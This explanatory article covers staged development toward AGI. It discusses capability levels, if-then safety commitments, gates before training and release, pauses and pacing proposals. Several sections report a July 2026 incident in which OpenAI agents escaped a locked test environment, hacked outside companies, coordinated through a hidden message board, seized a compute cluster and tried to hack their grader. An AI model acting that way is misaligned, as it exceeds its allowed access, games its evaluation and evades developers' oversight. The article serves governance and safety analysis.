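# Staged development of AGI: defining levels, testing current systems, and deciding whether to scale further

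## What staged development means

Staged development is a proposal for how companies and governments should approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. A developer first defines levels of ability between today's systems and AGI, then tests its existing systems to see which level they have reached, and only then plans a stronger system. For example, a company that makes coding assistants might define one level as writing code that a programmer still has to check, and the next as writing the code, testing it and supervising its launch without help. It would try its current assistant on real projects to see which level fits, then decide how to build a more capable one or, in stricter versions of the proposal, whether to build one at all.

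Most of the disagreement is about the decision whether to scale further. A rule that requires a developer to stop is harder to accept than a set order of work, which a developer can follow without ever slowing down.

### An order of inquiry

The academic survey *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) says the responsible way to approach AGI is to define its key levels, evaluate current systems against them, and then draw up a roadmap. It names three levels (embryonic, superhuman and ultimate) and puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at the lowest. The levels are meant to show where current systems stand, quantify their limits and motivate work on what comes next, which are aims of research more than of regulation.

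Feng and colleagues expect that developers will need larger models, more and better data, and systems that apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations to get from embryonic to superhuman AGI. They also call for "robust safety protocols and ethical guidelines" during this transition, and for rigorous oversight that keeps up with the technology during the step to ultimate AGI. But they do not say which test result should stop a developer from moving to the next level, how good the protocols have to be, or who checks. They come closest when they list the view that AGI is not viable without adequate safety measures among the remaining hurdles, but they do not define "adequate". Elsewhere they suggest that people may one day have to ask whether they should build a particular system, though their concern there is how much power and other resources it would use.

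They argue that halting all research that might lead to uncontrolled AI would require extraordinary global coordination and surveillance, and could destroy much of the technology's benefit. They instead favour continued advancement, with more investment in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), safety techniques made available to every group able to build powerful systems, and regulation that combines minimal interference with stringent oversight.

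A developer could follow all three steps, find that its model had reached the superhuman level while its safety work lagged far behind, and still scale further. Feng and colleagues also expect researchers to redefine the highest level as they learn more. That is sensible in a research programme, but it would be awkward in a rule, because a developer that can redefine the levels can also change the point at which it has to stop.

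### The conditional form

The form "do not proceed unless" comes from a different literature, on AI governance, much of which dates from 2023. In May of that year, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a developer should delay a planned training run, or pause one under way, if test results are worrying enough. They proposed testing both for dangerous capabilities and for alignment. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do great harm, for instance by mounting cyberattacks or helping someone acquire weapons, and alignment evaluations test whether it would be inclined to. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims go wrong.

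METR, an organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, turned this into a standing policy that September. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its present protections and when continuing would become too dangerous. The policy has to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Feng and colleagues lack the response part, which covers whether the developer will pause if a model exceeds the limits and the developer cannot quickly improve its protections. For the most extreme abilities, METR thought a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

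*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) asks major companies to promptly publish "if-then" commitments, to bridge the time until regulation is complete. In Karnofsky's (2024) formula, if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays if necessary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these commitments are now a key part of the safety frameworks that large developers publish. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers had made no clear, binding promise to halt.

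Feng and colleagues describe capability levels, which are grades of general ability. Governance papers mostly discuss capability thresholds, where one measured and usually dangerous ability triggers a requirement. A model could become dangerously good at biology without moving up a general level, and it could plausibly move up a level without crossing any threshold its developer had set. Anyone who wants to use levels to decide when to stop development therefore has to connect them to thresholds.

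The other difference is that an if-then commitment lets development continue by default until a test reveals danger. METR counted this as an advantage because people who fear AI and people who think that fear is premature could both support a rule under which developers halt if dangerous abilities appear and continue otherwise. METR added that the evaluations must be accurate enough. If testers miss a dangerous ability, this kind of rule allows development to continue. A stricter rule would hold development back until somebody had shown it to be safe, and poor tests would then tend to cause needless delay.

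### Where a gate can stand

A gate is a point at which development stops unless the developer has met stated conditions. Where to put one depends on how companies build models. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company trained GPT-2, an early language model, simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Post-training then shapes what the model can and will do. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Staff may then use the model inside the company (internal deployment) before the developer releases it to customers or the public.

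Scaling means making models more capable by adding computing power, data or training time, or by improving the training methods. METR used the word more broadly, to include better tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The broader meaning matters when deciding where to place gates, because a company that delays its next pretraining run can still make its existing model considerably more capable.

**Before training**, the model does not exist, so nobody can test it. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers study weaker models, both from earlier runs and from small experiments, and forecast what the planned run will produce. In a mature oversight system, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve the run. Stopping is safest at this stage because there is no model yet to steal or misuse, but the decision relies on forecasts, and new models often have abilities that their developers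 did not foresee.

Researchers can repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. After a bad result, they might look for the cause, change the data or the method, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues warn against adjustments that improve the test score without fixing the underlying problem. They also advise developers to keep other projects ready for any computers left idle, and not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

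**Before internal use.** Shevlane and colleagues define deployment as making a model available for use, and give products and interfaces for software developers as examples. METR also counts use by a company's own staff as deployment. It gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer could not reliably prevent users from getting that help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, "including internally". If it could not protect the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

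Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a gate this early. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had broken out of a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. A gate at release can't prevent harm that happens during testing. The incident also raises a problem for gates in general, because they depend on tests like the one that led to the hacking.

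**Before release**, the developer assesses whether the model is safe to deploy and what guardrails it needs. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period that includes access for outsiders. They also suggest that the developer widen access gradually as evidence builds up, and keep testing after release, because users find new applications and developers keep updating the model.

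### Staged release, pauses, pacing and prohibition

In public debate, people often confuse staged development with several proposals that sound similar. The proposals differ in what they delay and in what ends the delay.

Staged release delays publication of a full model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model over fears of misuse, publishing a version 8% of its size. It released larger versions in turn, an approach it began calling "staged release" that May, according to MIT Technology Review. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), the purpose was to leave time between releases to analyse risks and benefits.

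OpenAI learned more about GPT-2 between releases. *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which announced the last release nine months after the first, describes a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of the model's text. The version with 355 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full 1.5-billion version 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, though OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Testing before each release made the process quite close in spirit to staged development, but OpenAI had trained the full model before the first stage began, so the process only governed who could have GPT-2, not whether anyone should build it. Other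 groups had also released larger models before OpenAI finished.

A fixed pause is defined by its length. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also states that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but its request sets only a minimum length for the pause, with no test for resuming. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a pause made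 little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months, when the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

Pacing means controlling the rate of AI progress. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and puts the number of signatories at 1,224. The statement asked for the means to slow down later, but did not call for a slowdown yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement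 understated the danger. One signatory at OpenAI, by contrast, vowed to resist a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates".

Amodei's essay followed in September. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training. The need for outside confirmation makes pacing start to resemble staging, since evaluators who can withhold it can in effect stop a developer from proceeding. By contrast, a developer could obey a pure speed limit for years without meeting any safety condition.

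A conditional prohibition reverses the default by banning development until stated conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Its signatories do not quite agree on what it calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. The statement sets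 a single threshold at a very high level of ability, with no steps below it, and bars developers from crossing it from the start. Testing a model cannot show whether the public buy-in condition has been met.

### Questions for any scheme

Anyone who designs a staged scheme, or has to judge one, needs answers to at least these questions:

1. Why test before scaling? The tests have to reveal enough about the next system to be worth waiting for.
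2. What separates one level from the next, and can people with different ideas of AGI accept the same divisions?
3. Where do current systems stand? The answer depends partly on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out everything a model can do.
4. Which measure could rival developers share, when each has its own models and its own reasons to look good?
5. What must a developer show before it proceeds? It might have to show that a dangerous ability is absent, or that its safeguards would hold if the ability were present.
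6. If the developer cannot show it, which activities stop, and what has to happen before they resume?
7. What do people lose in the meantime? METR expected dangerous biological abilities to arrive together with very useful ones, in medical research for example.
8. Who decides, and what happens when a competitor refuses to wait? METR's 2023 proposal already allowed for this. A developer might in some circumstances keep scaling because others would not stop, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

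## The argument for testing before scaling

Tests take time and money, and a failed one can cost a developer a whole product, so anyone who wants to make testing a condition of further scaling has to explain why it is worth it. The argument has five premises:

1. New abilities arrive at points nobody predicted.
2. Safeguards take time to build and lag behind ability.
3. Some harms are irreversible.
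4. Harm can begin during training or internal use, before release.
5. Tests of today's systems give usable warning about the next ones.

The first four explain why a developer would want a warning, and the fifth claims that tests can supply one.

### Unpredicted abilities

A language model gets better at predicting text fairly smoothly as it grows, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues drew attention to this in 2022 with tasks such as multi-step reasoning, on which small models score no better than chance but scores climb steeply once models pass a certain size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says that models' general improvement with scale is highly predictable, but that it is very hard to predict which abilities will emerge and when.

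Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. The score jumps even though per-step accuracy improves gradually. Tracking per-step accuracy helps forecasters, but the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters for safety, because a cyberattack that fails at the ninth step may do little damage.

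Chance also affects results, and a better scoring method doesn't remove it. Training starts from random settings, so two otherwise identical models can turn out differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that, at many sizes, models that had learned addition fell into two groups, with some doing well on problems longer than those in their training and others doing badly. The researchers could produce a graph showing either a sudden breakthrough or steady improvement, depending on which runs they chose.

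In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using Pythia, a family of small models with saved copies from many points in each run. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped, at a different point in each run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten did at each size from 160 million parameters up, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The jump came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into the last version saved before the jump gave that version much of the ability.

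These models are tiny and the tasks are simple, so there is little basis for assuming that a skill such as designing a virus develops the same way. If it does, averages over many runs will be of limited use to a company that trains its largest model once. The skill could also appear halfway through the run, which is a reason to test at intervals.

The premise is a little too strong, because developers can forecast general progress and may learn to forecast more. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that researchers could identify the level of prediction error at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to emerge, and prepare for them during training. That is still a hope for future research, and developers cannot yet reliably list in advance what a given model will be able to do.

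### Safeguards that lag

Surprises would matter less if developers could build protections as quickly as new abilities appeared. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity makes the basic case for restraint, which is that safety work takes time and developers need enough time at each stage to ensure that the systems they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity.

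Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that catastrophe is near, gives some evidence that reliability lags behind ability in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team tested AI agents, comparing models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He calls an agent reliable if it gives consistent results, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell whether it has succeeded, and fails in ways people can recover from, which excludes deleting a company's live database. A reliable agent could still help a terrorist, so this isn't a measure of safety in general. But the results suggest that greater ability doesn't automatically bring the qualities overseers want.

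The lag differs between fields. Fist and Khan, who work on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, note that in cybersecurity a developer can give defenders early access to a new model so they can find and patch flaws before attackers get it. In biology, they think defenders might not be able to develop or distribute protective equipment in time to stop an attack with an engineered virus.

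People who accept that safety work needs more time disagree about how much. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. If he is right, tests applied honestly might hold back further scaling for most of a decade.

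### Irreversible harm, and harm before release

People made many earlier technologies safer by using them, having accidents and changing the design. This works if they can repair the damage or at least survive it. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but it can't recall model weights that thieves have copied, and nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. A developer that waits can still release its model later, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

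But delay also causes irreversible losses. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only if going ahead risks a much larger loss, or if the developer learns something while it waits. The worst cases are still hypothetical, so this premise relies more on reasoning than on a record of past harm.

Unreleased models caused harm in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Fist and Khan describe how separate copies of OpenAI's unreleased models found ways to communicate, told one another about software flaws and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster. The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the attack.

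The agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had built to isolate them. Better containment rather than an earlier gate may be the right response to the incident, and OpenAI could perhaps have kept training if it had isolated its agents properly. But until developers can trust their containment, they have a reason to check what a model might do before they give it tools and a hard task, even inside the company.

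### Warning from today's systems

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, that tests of today's systems provide evidence about the next ones. If one of the other premises failed, testing would become less urgent or could happen later. Developers who could predict new abilities could prepare safeguards on a schedule, with fewer tests. If safeguards were quick to build, or all harm were reversible, companies could release models and repair them as problems appeared. If harm began only at release, one good test beforehand might be enough. But if testing today's systems provided no evidence about the next ones, a gate before training would have no purpose. A developer would have to choose between going ahead without that evidence and stopping altogether, and the argument would support prohibiting development, or simply accepting the risk, better than it would support staged development.

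The premise was probably weaker in 2023, when studying models revealed little about their successors, but Amodei regards current models as a rich source of insight. The July incident is a fair example of why, since it revealed agents coordinating against their developer's wishes before they could do catastrophic damage. It also shows that a warning sign is useful only if somebody looks for it, since the message board existed for months.

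Tests are likely to give better warning about tendencies and general progress than about a specific new ability, given what Baherwani and colleagues found about chance. The warning should also be better when the next model differs less from the current one, so a developer can probably make its tests more useful by taking smaller steps. It can also test the finished model, which removes the need to extrapolate but means accepting whatever risk comes with training.

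### Reasons from governance

Some reasons for staged testing don't depend on how dangerous the next model is. Regulators, companies and the public need terms they all understand the same way, and "AGI" is a poor one. Toner (2026) recommends that people who expect AI to eventually change everything name the milestone they have in mind, such as the full automation of AI research. Fist and Khan think concrete thresholds might help opposing camps compromise, because the camps disagree partly about whether such automation is possible. Someone who is sure it will never happen gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

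It also helps to make commitments before money is at stake. A developer that decides now which test result would make it stop doesn't yet know how much stopping will cost, while later it may have a finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to launch. Governments have a similar problem. Fist and Khan expect that if AI began to advance much faster and serious risks appeared, public pressure could push politicians into badly designed or draconian rules. Their example is a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep new computing power from being useful elsewhere.

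Shared tests also let outsiders check what companies claim. Amodei proposes that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide body that would test leading models before release.

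Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies would help with a problem of trust. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause development, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he didn't think the call was genuine. An outside evaluator working inside the company could find out whether it had slowed down, which more statements from its chief executive could not establish.

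### Amodei's two concerns

In his September essay, Amodei says two things convinced him that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models.

His first concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already made a milder version of this point, that if systems can fully build their own successors, how people secure, monitor and shape them matters much more.

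The Hugging Face incident is the second. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that less severe incidents of this kind have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

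The evidence for the first concern is mixed. Fist and Khan point out that Anthropic's report on its Mythos models suggests a new, faster trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The second concern is based on a real event and an extrapolation from it. Amodei assumes that abilities will grow quickly while alignment remains about as poor, and he gives no calculation for the 6 to 12 months. Still, it is a good example of how testing one generation can give warning about the next.

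Neither concern led Amodei to support a pause. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asks for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of development generally. Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.

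### The case that danger is not close

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology and rearrange their work around it. They also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. They accept that capability will keep rising, but deny that people must therefore hand over power.

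On misalignment, they argue that a system would have to perform well in minor roles before anyone trusted it with major ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted some quickly would not be given more work. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle it. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements resolved the question.

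Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences to be outside the model, in email filters, secure software and the screening of people who order dangerous biological materials. Their reason is that whether a model's output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can determine the risks of AI well before deployment, and prefer resilience, which is the capacity to absorb harm and recover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". If they are right about this, tests of today's models are a weak basis for deciding whether to build the next one.

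The July incident counts against part of this case. During a test, OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, rather than receiving it as part of an important role after years of reliable performance. But the damage was small, and better security at the companies they attacked, the type of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have reduced it further.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, among them that AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority. The last seems the most important here. If research can show whether a risk is real, that is a reason to do it early, and testing current systems is part of that research. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want more funding for research on risks. They also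 concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible, and *AGI is not a milestone* calls for early warning systems for it. Narayanan repeated in 2026 that their framework holds unless a discontinuity of that kind occurs. The two sides disagree more about whether a developer should have to wait for the results before scaling further.

### A worked example

A calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows when a test is worth having. Suppose the next step has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Taking a safe step gains 10 units of whatever people value, taking a dangerous one loses 100, and stopping gains nothing. Running a test loses 0.5 units, and the test wrongly fails 10% of safe models.

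A developer that goes ahead without testing can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. It would do better to stop.

Now suppose that the test catches 80% of dangerous models, and that the developer proceeds only after a pass. There is an 81% chance that the model is safe and passes, which contributes 8.1. There is a 2% chance that it is dangerous and passes anyway, which costs 2. After subtracting 0.5 for the test, the plan is worth 5.6. The value changes with the share of dangerous models that the test catches:

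| Share of dangerous models caught | Value of testing, then proceeding after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6 |
| 80% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 24% | 0 |
| 10% | −1.4 |

Only a good test can make it reasonable for a developer to scale further. Without one, a careful developer would stop and get none of the benefits of further scaling.

If a test catches less than about 24% of dangerous models, the developer would do better to skip it, save the 0.5, and stop scaling. A test that catches only 10% provides no information, because it fails safe models as often as dangerous ones, and a developer that relied on it would be worse off than one that went ahead without testing. The share of dangerous models that real tests catch has to be measured, and it may differ from one danger to another.

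The test also has to catch a larger share of dangerous models when the possible harm is more widespread and irreversible. If a dangerous step caused a loss of 1,000 units, the test would have to catch more than 92% of dangerous models for the plan to have any value.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of reasoning, using a 10% risk as their example. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable set of past cases for AI catastrophe and no precise model of how it would happen. Estimates are personal judgments, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is strong if someone presents the 5.6 as a finding. The arithmetic is more useful for working out which beliefs would justify a test. With the other numbers unchanged and a test that catches 80%, testing is better than going ahead untested if the chance of danger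 is above about 2%, and better than stopping if it is below about 29%. People with quite different estimates could therefore agree to test. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would not, and the calculation can't show that they are wrong.

The example also treats a failed model as a complete loss. In practice, a developer could often fix the problem and try again, which makes testing more attractive, although the delay would be a disadvantage.

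### Why fixed stages?

A critic could accept this argument for testing but object that it doesn't justify fixed stages. Developers could test continuously and slow down whenever a result worried them, without dividing progress toward AGI into levels. The evidence on emergence seems to support this objection, because if abilities appear at random points, they can appear partway through a level. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold has special significance. They also compare AI benchmarks to false summits on a mountain, because when researchers reach the top of one, they discover its limitations and have to design another. Levels defined today could look arbitrary in two years.

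The best reply is that fixed stages let a developer precommit, or bind itself now because it expects to be tempted later. A developer that may test whenever it likes can postpone a test or explain away a bad result, and it makes those decisions when stopping is most expensive. With fixed stages, it makes some of those decisions in advance, by setting the date or the amount of computing power at which a test is due and the results that would stop the work. The threshold doesn't have to mark a natural boundary, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is easier to enforce than a request to drive sensibly, even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed.

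This reply justifies deciding in advance when to test and what happens if a system fails. It gives less support to defining each level in detail years ahead. A sensible scheme would let testers add new tests as they learned more, but make it hard to drop old ones. It would also keep testing between stages, since a dangerous ability might appear there. The reply works only if the commitment is binding, which requires someone outside the company who can object to a change in the rules, and preferably prevent it.

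## Defining levels of progress toward AGI

A developer that promises to stop and test at each level has to define the levels, and the wording can matter as much as the test results. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on graded levels, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence about how much human labour AI could replace. These answers differed without any dispute over test results. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, from sources published in 2024 and 2025, and accepts that others still need to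 repeat it.

### What to grade

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a claim that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. They drew six principles from them:

1. Judge a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism.
2. Grade both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
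3. Use cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system doesn't need a body to count as AGI.
4. Measure potential. A system that can do the work counts even if nobody has deployed it.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Define the stages on the way to AGI, and not only the endpoint.

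Grading ability avoids arguments about whether a machine understands anything or is conscious, which no accepted test can settle. But two systems can earn the same score by different methods, one of which may work much better than the other on harder tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can load an entire codebase into its context window (the text it can take in at once). This takes a lot of computation, and it fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

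Tools raise a similar problem. *AGI is not a milestone* describes a future model that is mediocre at chess but can download a chess engine and win. Whether this counts as skill at chess depends on whether testers grade the model alone or with its tools. For safety, testing the model with its tools is usually more informative, since anyone misusing it would probably have them too.

A definition of AGI that requires only breadth would include a system that attempts everything but is often wrong, which is why Morris and colleagues objected to calling the 2023 chatbots AGI. Requiring only depth would include a chess program. A definition that requires both has to specify the tasks and how many of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues leave both open, though they expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, because people can't do every task either.

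The fourth principle matters most for staged development. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is hard to confirm until companies have put a system to work. Deciding whether to release a system requires a level that testers can check beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor object that laboratory tests can't establish whether a system meets such a definition at all. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. It is therefore difficult to define levels that testers can check early and that are also tied to the effects people care about.

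A system's rating also depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would grade English writing against adults who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose that 20% of adults can program and that a model beats 30% of those programmers. It is at the 30th percentile among programmers but at about the 86th among all adults, because it also beats the 80% who can't program (80 + 0.3 × 20 = 86). The first figure is more useful for judging whether the model could replace a programmer, and the second for judging how much it adds to the abilities of an ordinary user, including one who wants to write malicious software.

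### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues modeled their scale on the standard levels of driving automation. The scale has six levels of performance, and they apply each one separately to narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and to general ones.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
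| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
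| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A general system is rated by the minimum level it achieves across most tasks. In September 2023, the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI best matches what most people had meant by "AGI", and that reaching it may bring rapid social change.

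DALL-E 2 shows how two of the principles can lead to different ratings. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because it made better images than most people can draw. They thought it might only be Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write prompts that produced its best images. They wanted benchmarks to reflect performance in actual use. That is reasonable for a buyer, but a safety tester should probably care more about the Expert rating, since a determined attacker can learn to write good prompts.

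The scale makes it much easier to rule out that a system has reached a level than to show that it has. Testers can rule it out by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Showing that the system has reached the level requires it to pass most of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that testers add as they go, and Morris and colleagues did not propose such a benchmark. This is a sensible guard against hype, but in a staged scheme, a company whose duties began at the Competent level would gain by publicising its model's failures.

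Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a scale of its own:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | AI likely to make it practical | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
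| 3: Collaborator | People and AI coordinate as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and people guide it or do parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Virtuoso AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Ability and autonomy have separate scales because greater ability makes more autonomy possible but not necessary. A company could build an Expert system and let people use it only as a tool. A developer or regulator can therefore restrict a system's autonomy instead of its ability, which is often faster.

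The top level assumes a system that acts in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. A developer can give a system autonomy well before the system can handle it. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, for example, had enough freedom to act on their own but plainly did not fit the top level's description.

### Embryonic, superhuman and ultimate AGI

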